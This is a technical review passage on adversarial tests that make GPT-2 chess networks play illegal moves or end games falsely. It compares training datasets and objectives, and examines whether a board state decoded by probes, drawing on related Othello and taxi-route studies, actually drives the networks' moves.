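Balogh and Jelasity write that in almost all cases, the vast majority of successful attacks produce an illegal move rather than a false ending. They name a few exceptions, including IMO against the next-token network trained on ten million random games, where false endings slightly outnumber illegal moves.

They name fewer exceptions than their detailed figures contain. They used five search rules to test each of 12 GPT-2 networks trained on random games, which makes 60 combinations. False endings outnumber illegal moves in 12 of the 60 combinations, all with networks trained on two million or ten million games.

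Early endings in the training data cannot fully explain false endings. Networks trained on random games also produce them, although every random training game ends under the rules, by checkmate, stalemate, repetition or insufficient material. Human players resign or agree to draws, which could teach a network to stop early, but more early endings in the training data do not reliably produce more false endings. In Millionbase, a collection of high-quality human games, 94% of games end early, yet under a random-move attack, the next-token network trained on it produces a false ending in 3.5% of runs and an illegal move in 72.4%.

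Resignations may not fully explain the false endings, even where that explanation seems to fit best. When SMM, which plays the moves the model ranks highest, attacks the next-token Lichess network, 21.2% of runs end in a false ending and only 3.0% in an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this network has partly overfitted to the early endings in its data. But SMM also produces more false endings than illegal moves (13.6% against 4.5%) in the next-token network trained on eight million games by the chess engine Stockfish, none of which end early.

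The network may instead be mistaking a check for checkmate. To recognise checkmate, it must establish that no piece can capture the attacker or block the attack, and that the king has no safe square. If it misses a single escape, it will end the game too soon. A tester could examine this by recording, for each false ending, whether Black was in check and how many legal moves remained. This explanation would be likely if most false endings came in positions with a check and only one or two legal replies, but not if they came in quiet positions with dozens of moves.

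### Why a rare error is not a mastered rule

Balogh and Jelasity warn that a type of error may be rare in their results only because other errors are easier to cause. A run stops at the first failure, so an error that usually appears early hides those that would have come later. If a network always moves a missing piece by its tenth reply, the test can't show whether it would have castled illegally on its twentieth.

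The next-token networks trained on random games illustrate the problem. The first two columns of results below come from IMO's attacks. The last column covers unseen games that end in checkmate or stalemate, and gives the share in which the network predicted the end only after the final move.

| Training games | Runs ending in an illegal move | Runs ending in a false ending | Games with the end correctly identified |
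|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 84.2% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| 2 million | 69.5% | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 million | 44.5% | 50.2% | 68.1% |

False endings become more than three times as common under attack, even though the networks get much better at identifying the end of a game. One likely reason is that illegal moves become harder to provoke, so more runs continue until the adversary finds a false ending. The larger datasets may also make the network more likely to predict an end, whether or not the game is over. The tester could distinguish between these explanations by giving all three networks the same set of positions that are almost checkmate.

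The opposite case is a network trained on Millionbase to spread its probability over all legal moves. It never ended a game falsely in 1,000 runs with random moves or in 1,000 runs with SMM. But it also missed the end of every completed test game, so it probably almost never predicts an end, and the absence of false endings is not evidence that it can recognise checkmate.

To test one type of error, the adversary can ignore the others when it chooses a move. For a type T, IMO's formula becomes

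f(s + a) = max M(b | s + a), over all b ∉ W(s + a) of type T

The run should also continue after failures of other types. The test program can record each failure and play the network's most likely legal move instead, which keeps the sequence valid, so later failures still count against soundness. The tester can then divide the number of castling errors, for example, by the number of positions in which the king and a rook stood on their original squares. If there were few such positions, the test has shown little about castling.

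### Do the mistakes follow a consistent rule?

A network might have learned a wrong rule for a certain situation, and so make the same mistake whenever that situation arises. Or it might have no rule for the situation, and make a mistake after one sequence but not after another that leads to the same position.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, looked for this difference in GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. GPT-4o repeated its mistakes when they changed a prompt's wording or language, but it often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They conclude that its answers may not reflect a single world model. Balogh and Jelasity count errors by type but do not test whether the same error recurs. A tester could check this with a log of failures.

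The simplest check is to sample the reply to each failed sequence several times. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. Even an illegal move that the model produces 90% of the time would meet this standard only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). The check separates near-certain errors from those where an illegal move is only slightly more likely than a legal one. It cannot reveal a general rule, because it uses the same sequence every time.

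The tester should next reach the same position by a different order of moves. The example position also arises after g1f3 b8c6 e2e4 e7e5 f1b5. If the network plays c8g4 after both sequences, the error may depend on the position. If it plays c8g4 after only one, the order of moves affects its output, although Black's legal moves here are the same either way.

*Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (2025) requires a model to respond identically to prompts with the same meaning and differently to prompts with different meanings. A network that played c8g4 in every position would meet the first condition without following any rule about bishops, so the tester also needs positions in which the supposed rule predicts no error.

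A harder check, closer to Wolfram and Schein's substantially different prompts, asks about the same part of the board in another way. Suppose the network plays c8g4. There are at least two consistent explanations:

- The network has lost the pawn on d7. It should then treat d8d5 as a possible queen move, since the pawn no longer blocks the queen, and give a low probability to d7 as a starting square.
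- The network has the right position but allows bishops to jump. It should then also treat f8h6, which jumps over the pawn on g7, as possible, while still moving the pawn on d7 normally.

The tester can supply d8 or f8 as the starting square and read the probabilities of the ending squares. If the network rejects both d8d5 and f8h6, neither explanation fits. This check works best on networks trained on random games, because a network that imitates good players also gives low probabilities to legal but bad moves.

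If a candidate rule passes these checks, the tester can write it as a program and see whether it predicts failures that weren't used to find it. The rule must also predict when the network will move legally. A rule that lets every bishop jump over pieces would explain c8g4, but it would be wrong if the network almost never made such a move in a thousand other positions with a blocked bishop.

The failures can also serve as a fixed catalogue for testing later versions of the model. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) did this for medicine, using mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. It measured how often language models repeated each mistake when the same clinical situation appeared in superficially different forms. Within a given model, consistency in applying a medical concept did not predict vulnerability to mistakes about that concept. If chess networks are similar, a tester could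 not find a network's weak points from the consistency of its replies, and would still have to search for illegal moves directly.

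## Comparing training data and training objectives

The test can also help a developer choose training data and objectives that make a network break the rules less often. To compare these choices in chess, Balogh and Jelasity trained one GPT-2 network for each of the 24 combinations of six sets of training games and four training objectives. All the networks have the same design and training settings, so a comparison can vary only the games or only the objective.

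### Six datasets and four objectives

Three of the datasets consist of random legal moves. The other three are curated, meaning that the players were trying to win.

| Training set | Games | Moves | Moves per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | 500,000 | 48 million | 97 |
| Random-2M | 2 million | 194 million | 97 |
| Random-10M | 10 million | 969 million | 97 |
| Millionbase-500k | 500,000 | 37 million | 75 |
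| Stockfish-8M | 7.9 million | 642 million | 81 |
| Lichess-16M | 16.2 million | 1,138 million | 70 |

Millionbase and Lichess contain human games. In the Stockfish games, the engine Stockfish always plays White against engines of varying strength. The network plays Black in the test, so a network trained on these games mostly imitates Stockfish's opponents.

Random games last longer than curated ones, so the number of games is a poor measure of how much data a network received. Lichess-16M has 62% more games than Random-10M but only 17% more moves.

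Two of the four objectives are next-token prediction (NT) and the legal-distribution objective (PD), which trains the network to spread probability evenly over all the legal tokens. The other two add a joint probe (JP) on the network's last layer to each of these, so that training reduces the sum of the prediction error and the probe's error. Balogh and Jelasity tried giving the probe's error different weights, but this made no meaningful difference.

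After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5, Black has 30 legal moves. If the recorded game continues a7a6, NT trains the network to predict a7 and then a6. PD ignores the player's choice and gives equal probability to every legal next token. Twelve squares hold a black piece that can move, so each gets a target probability of 1/12, and every other token gets zero. After a7, the targets are 1/2 for a6 and 1/2 for a5. If the first token is f8 instead, each of the bishop's five destinations gets 1/5. When a pawn promotes, each of the four possible pieces gets 1/4.

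These targets make some moves more likely than others. The king has only one legal move, e8e7, so that move's target is 1/12, or 8.3%. The bishop move f8c5 gets 1/12 × 1/5, or 1.7%.

In the terms of Gold's theorem, NT learns from a text, while PD has something closer to an informant, because its targets also show which continuations are illegal. PD needs the validity checker during training to list the legal tokens at every point in every game, and JP needs the true board position after every move. Both are easy to provide in chess. But a researcher who trains a model on proteins to discover their unknown rules cannot use PD, which requires those rules.

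The next table gives the percentage of runs with greedy decoding that ended in a failure. RM stands for random moves. "Summed" is the version of IMO that looks for the largest total probability of illegal replies.

| Training set | RM, NT | RM, PD | RM, NT+JP | RM, PD+JP | Summed, NT | Summed, PD | Summed, NT+JP | Summed, PD+JP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | 95.4 | 97.5 | 95.4 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
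| Random-2M | 85.4 | 93.1 | 84.8 | 93.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Random-10M | 67.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 | 83.9 | 99.4 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 91.1 |
| Millionbase-500k | 82.3 | 99.4 | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Stockfish-8M | 14.9 | 91.3 | 17.6 | 93.1 | 64.4 | 98.5 | 66.1 | 99.0 |
| Lichess-16M | 10.7 | 91.4 | 7.5 | 85.2 | 48.1 | 95.1 | 41.7 | 94.7 |

The original IMO succeeded in at least 97.2% of runs against every network trained on random games, but in fewer than 40% against the Lichess networks trained with NT or NT+JP.

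### More data or more training

The random games show the effect of training set size most clearly, because the three sets contain the same kind of game. With NT, the success rate of random moves falls from 95.4% to 67.3% as the training set grows from 500,000 to ten million games. IMO's success rate hardly changes, but its runs get longer, averaging 20.9 moves against the network trained on 500,000 games, 27.9 with two million and 51.5 with ten million. The network fails in almost all of these runs, so their average length is a good measure of how long it lasts before failing.

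Balogh and Jelasity conclude that more data reliably makes a network sounder, regardless of the kind of game or the objective. However, each network went through its training set three times and was updated after every 512 games, which comes to about 2,900 updates with 500,000 games and 59,000 with ten million. The networks trained on more data therefore also received 20 times as many updates. To separate the two effects, a researcher could train a network on the 500,000 games for 60 passes instead of three. If it did as well as the ten-million-game network, the variety of the games would not matter much.

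The curated sets are weaker evidence about the effect of dataset size, because they also differ in who was playing. Random moves succeed in 82.3% of runs against the Millionbase network and 10.7% against the Lichess network, both trained with NT. The Lichess set has 30 times as many moves.

Random-500k and Millionbase-500k are similar enough in size to compare random games with curated ones. With NT, random moves succeed more often against the network trained on random games (95.4% of runs) than against the Millionbase network (82.3%). But runs against the Millionbase network are shorter, and the two networks fail about equally often per reply (2.4% for Random-500k and 2.5% for Millionbase). With this little data, the kind of game seems to make no difference to how often random moves cause a failure.

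### The joint probe

Adding a joint probe to training makes the board position much easier to read from the network. With Random-10M and NT, a separate probe correctly identifies 88% of the squares that hold a piece or that it predicts hold one. A joint probe gets practically all of them right, but the network does not follow the rules noticeably better.

The table above contains twelve pairs of networks that differ only in the joint probe. Under random moves, the probe lowers the success rate in six pairs, raises it in five and leaves it unchanged in one. The largest change is 6.2 percentage points. Balogh and Jelasity call the effect negligible, and these results are about what one would expect if the probe did nothing and the networks differed by chance.

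One possible exception is the test that starts from 60 random moves, where random play succeeds in 49.5% of runs against the NT Lichess network and in 34.3% against the one with a joint probe. With 1,000 runs against each network, the random choice of openings cannot plausibly explain the 15-point gap. The gap could still come from chance in training, since there is only one network of each kind. Training five more of each would show whether the probe helps in unfamiliar positions.

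### Does training on all legal moves help?

Balogh and Jelasity write that PD networks are harder to attack than NT networks, and that PD is a more explicit way of learning the rules. Yet in their own results, random moves succeed more often against the PD network for all six training sets. Both statements can be true, because they rest on different measures. These are the results for the two Random-10M networks without a joint probe:

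| Measure | NT | PD | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves on unseen games | 99.86% | 99.85% | Neither |
| Unaided games with a failure | 26.3% | 92.1% | NT |
| RM: runs with a failure | 67.3% | 87.4% | NT |
| RM: average moves after the prefix | 106.5 | 131.3 | PD |
| RM: failures per reply | 1.3% | 1.3% | Neither |
| IMO: runs with a failure | 97.2% | 99.2% | NT, slightly |
| IMO: average moves after the prefix | 51.5 | 81.4 | PD |
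| IMO: failures per reply | 3.8% | 2.4% | PD |

The argument for PD is that it produces longer runs. Balogh and Jelasity report that runs against weak adversaries are nearly three times as long with PD. For example, runs with SMM grow from 46.7 moves to 125.5 for the Random-10M networks. But most of the short NT runs ended because the game was over, while 90% of the PD runs ended in a failure.

Runs with IMO do not have this problem, since nearly all of them end in a failure with either objective. They show that the effect of PD depends on the amount of data:

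| Training set | NT | PD | NT+JP | PD+JP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | 20.9 | 18.7 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| Random-2M | 27.9 | 34.6 | 27.9 | 29.7 |
| Random-10M | 51.5 | 81.4 | 50.1 | 95.4 |

When trained on 500,000 games, the PD networks fail slightly sooner than the NT networks. When trained on ten million, they last 58% longer without a joint probe (JP) and 90% longer with one. The joint probe otherwise changes little, so the two JP columns roughly repeat the experiment, and they show the same trend. This is the best evidence in the study that PD helps.

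PD's results for random moves are worse partly because its networks collapse after move 150. Balogh and Jelasity's breakdown of failures probably stops at that move. For Random-10M, it covers 25.7% of runs with NT and only 11.8% with PD. If it does stop there, PD more than halves the failures in games of ordinary length. Fewer NT runs last long enough to reach move 150.

The same calculation is less favourable to PD on human games. In the Lichess networks, 7.3% of runs break down with NT and 16.7% with PD, but the PD runs are more than twice as long, so the two networks fail at about the same rate per reply, roughly 0.3%. For Millionbase, PD is worse, because random moves succeed in 99.4% of runs with PD and 82.3% with NT, and the PD runs are shorter.

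Greedy decoding may also put PD at a disadvantage. In the example position, an ideal PD network gives each of the twelve legal starting squares a probability of 8.3%. Small errors therefore determine which square greedy decoding picks, and it would pick an illegal square that got only about 9%. An ideal NT network trained on random games gives each piece a probability in proportion to its number of legal moves. The bishop on f8 gets 5/30, or 16.7%, while the king gets 1/30, or 3.3%. Greedy decoding then picks a piece with many legal moves, which may be a safer choice when the network is slightly wrong about the board. A researcher could test this explanation by changing the PD targets so that every whole move is equally likely.

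PD does teach the rules better by another measure. Balogh and Jelasity compared the set of legal moves with the set to which the network gave a probability of at least 1%. They divided the number of moves in both sets by the number in at least one of them. If 30 moves are legal and the network accepts 24 of them along with 6 illegal ones, the score is 24/36, or 0.67. PD improved this score throughout the game, most visibly for networks trained on curated games. But the measure also penalises a network for leaving out legal moves, so it partly measures completeness. A sound network that always accepts only one good move would score badly.

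### Detours in taxi routes and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also compared three kinds of training data, using networks trained to give turn-by-turn directions between two points in Manhattan. Some networks were trained only on the shortest path for each trip. Others were trained on "noisy" shortest paths, made by randomly changing the lengths of the streets, much as traffic might change travel times. The rest were trained on random walks through the city.

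In the test, the network received a starting point and a destination that it had not seen together in training, and wrote the route one turn at a time. At each turn, the researchers forced a detour with a fixed probability. The detour was either a random legal turn or, in the adversarial version, the legal turn the network ranked lowest. Every detour left the destination reachable within the limit of 100 directions. A route counted as valid only if the network completed it without an error.

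They ran a similar test on Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games of random moves. The table shows the share of valid routes or games with adversarial detours:

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Manhattan, noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
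| Manhattan, random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Othello, championship games | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Without detours, the networks perform almost identically. When detours replace one turn in ten, the networks trained on purposeful routes or games nearly always fail, while those trained on random ones hardly ever do. But with adversarial detours at 75% of turns, only 51% of the random-walk network's routes are valid.

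The shortest-path set contains 2.9 million routes, the noisy set 31 million and the random-walk set 91 million. The networks also differ in size, because Vafa and colleagues used whichever of two sizes did best on held-out routes for each set. The shortest-path network has 89.3 million parameters and the other two have 1.5 billion each.

Size alone is unlikely to explain the result on the map. The noisy-path network had 14 times as many training tokens and 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path network, yet it was just as fragile. The random-walk network was the same size as the noisy-path network and had less than three times as much training data. It would be strange if this smaller increase in data explained the improvement when the 14-fold increase had no effect.

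The Othello result is harder to interpret because the synthetic set was more than a hundred times as large as the championship set. In chess, the network trained on 500,000 Millionbase games also did far worse against random moves than the one trained on 16 million Lichess games. Some of the gap in Othello may therefore come from the number of games. A fairer test would compare the championship network with one trained on the same number of random games.

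### Why random data may teach the rules better

In a game between good players, bad moves are about as rare as illegal ones. In the example position, Black could legally play e8e7, but the king would then block both the queen and a bishop. Black could not legally castle with e8g8. A strong player would make neither move, so a network trained only to predict the next token can do that well without learning which one is legal. Balogh and Jelasity make this point about curated games, citing Li and colleagues as well as Vafa and colleagues. In random games, Black plays e8e7 one in every 30 times this position arises, and never plays e8g8.

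The difference shows in how widely the networks spread their predictions, which perplexity measures. A network with a perplexity of N is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among N equally likely tokens. With NT, perplexity is 2.2 for the Lichess network and 5.8 for the Random-10M network. With PD, the Lichess network's perplexity rises to 5.9.

Random data also covers more unusual situations. A taxi that follows shortest paths rarely drives away from its destination, so a network trained on those routes has few examples of how to recover from a wrong turn.

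Yet the chess results for NT seem to favour training on curated games. Random moves succeed far less often against the Lichess and Stockfish networks than against the Random-10M network. Quick wins and familiar openings explain some of the Lichess network's advantage. But even when games begin with 60 random moves, random play and IMO succeed less often against the Lichess network than they do against the Random-10M network from familiar openings.

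Balogh and Jelasity did not test the Random-10M network from the longer openings, so their results do not show which of the two networks would do better from the same positions.

A network trained on good games can often produce a legal move by identifying one good move, without having learned which other moves are legal. This stops working when the position contains no move it identifies as good. Random data probably teaches the full set of legal moves better, and the detour tests suggest that this helps when play takes an unusual course. It is not yet known whether it leads to fewer illegal moves in chess.

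### Training a network to predict its own next state

PD and JP both require information beyond the training sequences. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proposes NextLat, an objective that needs only the sequences.

A transformer can look back at every earlier token whenever it makes a prediction, so it doesn't need to keep a summary of the current situation, such as the taxi's location, and update it with each turn. NextLat pushes the transformer to keep such a summary. During training, a small second network predicts the transformer's next hidden state, h(t+1), from the next token and the current hidden state, h(t), which is the output of the transformer's last layer after t tokens. The second network can't look at any earlier tokens, so h(t) has to contain all the information about the past that the prediction requires.

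The second network then applies the same step to its own prediction, and repeats this until it has predicted d states in a row. The full loss has three parts:

L = L(next token) + λ₁ L(state) + λ₂ L(KL)

L(state) = average over i = 1, …, d of SmoothL1(h(t+i), ĥ(t+i))

Here ĥ is a predicted state and h the actual one. SmoothL1 measures the distance between them, using the square of small differences and the absolute value of large ones. Training treats the actual state as a fixed target because the transformer might otherwise reduce the error by making all its states alike. L(KL) compares the next-token probabilities that follow from the predicted state with those that follow from the actual state, and is used to adjust only the second network. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two added terms. After training, the transformer works without the second network.

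Teoh and colleagues prove that if the network predicts both the next token and the next state perfectly, then h(t) is a belief state, meaning that it contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. The theorem does not guarantee a sound network. A belief state may also contain irrelevant details, so two routes to the same intersection can still produce different states. The theorem also concerns sequences that follow the same statistics as the training data, while an adversary looks for sequences that deviate from them.

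Teoh and colleagues used the random-walk routes of Vafa and colleagues for their experiment on the Manhattan map. They compared NextLat with next-token training and with two objectives that predict several future tokens, multi-token prediction (MTP) and a related method called JTP. They set the horizon d to 8 for every objective except next-token training.

| Objective | Valid routes | Sequence compression | Effective rank | Valid routes with detours |
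|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85.0% |
| MTP | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95.0% |
| JTP | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87.0% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95.0% |

Sequence compression, a measure from Vafa and colleagues, tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two different routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the hidden states occupy, so a lower number means a more compact representation. The detours replace the network's choice with a random legal turn 75% of the time.

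NextLat only ties with MTP on detours, although Teoh and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the other objectives on all their measures. MTP also scores ten points higher than next-token training on detours, with no improvement in sequence compression. The ability that sequence compression measures therefore does not seem to be what makes a network robust to random detours.

Longer training may matter as much as the objective. Vafa and colleagues trained their random-walk network for one pass through the data, and its sequence compression was 0.50. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes because performance was still improving after one, and their next-token network reached 0.65. With NextLat, the score rose to 0.71. The first increase is larger, but other differences between the two studies may have contributed to it.

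Neither figure measures how NextLat would do against an adversary that searches for errors. The chess test could measure this, since Teoh and colleagues have released their code. A NextLat network trained on the ten million random games would be directly comparable with the existing NT and PD networks.

### A checklist for comparing recipes

A tester can already follow the advice below on openings, game length and search rules using the 48 chess networks on Hugging Face, but the rest of the advice requires training new networks.

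- Match the amount of data in moves or tokens. About 13.8 million Lichess games contain as many moves as the ten million random games.
- Match the amount of training too, or vary it separately.
- Train several networks with each recipe and report how much they differ.
- Start all networks from the same openings. Include some from each training set and some random ones that none of the networks has seen.
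- Give every network the same number of replies, and report failures per reply as well as the attack success rate.
- Report failures beyond the longest training game separately. An objective can improve play within that length and still look worse overall.
- Run several search rules against each network, including one that looks for illegal replies. Random moves and IMO can disagree about which objective is better.
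- State what each recipe needs besides the sequences, such as a list of legal moves or the true board position.
- Measure what the recipe costs in other respects, such as how well the network plays.

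## Whether the board position decoded from a model drives its moves

A chess network may make an illegal move because it represents the board incorrectly. To check, a tester can use a probe to decode a board position from the network's activations and compare it with the real one. This comparison can explain the illegal move only if the network uses the decoded position to choose its moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that most of their networks hardly use it. But when other researchers edited the decoded position inside Othello and chess networks, the moves changed to fit the edited board.

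### What the probe measures

Each of the 12 layers in Balogh and Jelasity's GPT-2 networks produces a vector of 768 numbers for every token. Their probe takes the last layer's vector, h, at the token that completes a move. For each square s it calculates

P(contents of s) = softmax(W_s h)

W_s has 13 rows of 768 weights, one row for each possible content of the square. The softmax function turns the 13 scores into probabilities. The probe is linear, so each score is only a weighted sum of the 768 numbers. A weighted sum is too simple to work out a chess position from a list of moves, so if the probe succeeds, the network must have done most of the computation.

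However, the network may not use the decoded board position to choose its moves. Belinkov warns in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that probing can show that activations correlate with a property, but not whether the property affects the network's predictions. In an extreme example from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a probe did considerably better than chance at decoding a property that was random noise, unrelated to the network's task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that later layers may also not use the information an earlier layer contains.

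These are the probes' accuracies on unseen games for the next-token networks. "Piece squares" are squares that hold a piece or that the probe predicts hold one.

| Training set | Separate probe, all squares | Separate probe, piece squares | Joint probe, all squares | Joint probe, piece squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | 84.2% | 60.1% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Random-2M | 91.8% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
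| Random-10M | 95.5% | 88.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Millionbase-500k | 90.1% | 74.7% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| Stockfish-8M | 96.4% | 88.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Lichess-16M | 97.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Empty squares inflate whole-board accuracy. When only ten pieces are left, a probe that labels every square empty gets 54 of 64 right, or 84%. Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes get worse at locating pieces as a game goes on, while overall accuracy stays high because more squares are empty. Even at 95.5% accuracy, the probe misclassifies almost three squares in an average position. The researchers tried giving piece squares up to 20 times more weight in training, which improved piece accuracy slightly but made no difference to BSO, the adversary that uses the probe.

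### Signs that the decoded position has little influence

BSO plays the move after which the probe errs most. Against the next-token Random-10M network, it causes an illegal move in only 13.4% of runs, compared with 44.5% for IMO. Balogh and Jelasity take this lower rate as a sign that errors in the decoded position have little effect on the network's moves.

The paper's breakdown of failures by kind makes this less clear. It shows that BSO causes illegal moves in more runs than random play does against 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games, even though BSO's runs are shorter. Random play has a higher overall success rate because of failures that the breakdown leaves out, probably those after move 150. So in games of ordinary length, positions that are hard for the probe do seem hard for the network. This could still be only a correlation, since a strange game might cause errors in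 both.

Balogh and Jelasity also point to the joint probes, which decode the board almost perfectly but don't make the networks follow the rules noticeably better. A network could make this decoding possible by storing a copy of the position that it doesn't use to predict moves. But it might also have tracked the board well enough in earlier layers before the probe was added, leaving the extra training little to improve.

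A third argument is based on gradients. The gradient of a prediction error with respect to h is the direction in which a small change to h would increase that error fastest. Balogh and Jelasity calculated one gradient for the next-token prediction error and another for the probe's error, using 10,000 training games per network. The average cosine distance between them, which is 1 for perpendicular directions, ranged from 0.966 to 1.000 across the 24 networks. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the representation.

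That conclusion is stronger than the measurement allows. For a linear output head with weights W, the gradient is

g = Wᵀ(p − y)

where p is the predicted probabilities and y the target. It therefore depends on the prediction's error, not just on the information the head uses. In random games, the target token is a random choice among the legal ones. A network that predicts those choices with the right probabilities has errors that point one way or another by chance, and their average alignment with the probe's errors will be close to zero. A joint probe that is almost always right has hardly any error left to compare.

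The gradients can also be perpendicular when the probe's output and the move prediction depend on the same earlier computation. Suppose an early layer computes that d7 is occupied and writes the result to two separate parts of h, one used by the probe and the other by the move prediction. The gradients will be perpendicular, and changing the probe's copy will not affect the move, but changing the result in the early layer will affect both the probe's output and the move.

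### Does the network play legally on a wrong board?

If the network relied on a wrong decoded board, some of its illegal moves would be legal on that board. Balogh and Jelasity checked this for the illegal moves that BSO caused. The table gives the share that were legal on the decoded board.

| Training set | NT | PD | NT+JP | PD+JP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | 38.6% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 46.0% |
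| Random-2M | 27.9% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 25.9% |
| Random-10M | 14.4% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Millionbase-500k | 30.5% | 51.4% | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| Stockfish-8M | 18.1% | 12.4% | 3.4% | 18.4% |
| Lichess-16M | 19.3% | 9.3% | 2.3% | 14.2% |

This reading follows the caption of their table. In the main text, they describe the figures as the opposite, the share of illegal moves that were also illegal on the probe's board. Only the caption fits their conclusion that a misled probe rarely explains an illegal move, so the main text is probably wrong.

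For the three largest training sets, at least four in five of the illegal moves are also illegal on the decoded board. For the two sets of 500,000 games, between a quarter and just over half of the illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board, so decoding errors could explain a larger share of them.

A low share does not show that the network ignores the board, because the network could misapply a rule to the correct position, for example by castling out of check. The share also has to be low when a joint probe decodes the true board almost every time, because the move is illegal on that board by definition.

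Balogh and Jelasity also compared the legal moves on the decoded board with the moves to which the network assigns a probability of at least 1%. The two sets differ considerably, most strikingly in the next-token networks with a joint probe, where the set from the decoded board always matches the true legal moves but the network's own set does not.

The 1% threshold accounts for some of this disagreement. A network that imitates good players gives many legal moves a probability below 1% because they are bad moves. A perfect PD network can also give legal moves less than 1%. If twelve pieces can move and one of them has nine possible destinations, each of that piece's moves should get 1/12 × 1/9, or 0.9%. The comparison is fairest for next-token networks trained on random games, since 30 equally likely moves get 3.3% each.

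### Editing the board inside an Othello network

A more direct test of whether a network uses the decoded position is to change that position and see what the network predicts. Li and colleagues did this with OthelloGPT, their eight-layer network trained on random Othello games. They left the input moves unchanged and adjusted the activations until a probe decoded a different disc on one square. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted how many of these predictions were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

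The predictions contained 2.68 such errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have memorised replies to them. On those boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Li and colleagues needed a non-linear probe, since their linear ones misread more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the difficulty lay in the labels. Their linear probe classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and its accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. An edit then required only adding a vector from the probe's weights to the activations:

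x′ = x + αp

Here p is the direction for the new contents of the square, and α sets the size of the edit. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) changed several squares at once and still got almost no errors. They tried many edit sizes for each test position, so their result is a best case for editing.

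OthelloGPT may also find moves without using the decoded board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that it may use simpler rules when few empty squares remain. But editing the decoded board in the second half of the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

### Editing the board inside a chess network

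Othello is an easier case than chess. Each square has three possible states instead of 13, and a move consists only of the square where a disc goes. The successful Othello edits also used a network trained on random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that earlier attempts to edit an Othello network trained on human games had poor results.

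Karvonen suspected that the human Othello dataset was too small, and trained two chess networks on 16 million Lichess games, the same collection that Balogh and Jelasity later used. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen removed the piece that the network was about to move from the decoded board by subtracting a probe vector, then sampled five new moves. The share of moves that were legal on the edited board rose from 41.0% to 90.4% for the 8-layer network and from 40.5% to 92.0% for the 16-layer one.

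After the edit, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the edited board, but only 85.4% were legal on the original one. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only because the deleted piece was gone, for example when another piece moved to its square. An edit that only stopped the network from choosing the deleted piece, without changing its representation of the board, would not explain those moves.

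Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, used a network much closer to Balogh and Jelasity's. It is a 12-layer GPT-2 with 768-number vectors and the same tokens for moves, though it was trained on 94 million Lichess games. They also deleted a piece, then measured the probability the network gave to next tokens that could form part of a legal move on the edited board. The average rose from 0.41 to 0.888 over almost 500,000 edits. A random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the size of the change alone cannot explain the effect.

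Davis and colleagues made their edits within roughly the first 17 moves of ordinary games. Neither they nor Karvonen used positions that an adversary had chosen to cause errors. Their results show that chess networks can use a decoded board, but don't show that the networks do so in the positions where they fail.

### The choice of layer

These results and Balogh and Jelasity's can both be correct, because the probes look at different layers. Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network:

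| Layer edited | Legal moves on the edited board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the fifth layer alone works almost as well as editing several layers together. Editing only the last layer gives 42.5%, hardly better than the 41.0% without an edit. A tester who had tried only the last layer would have concluded that the board position does not affect the network's moves.

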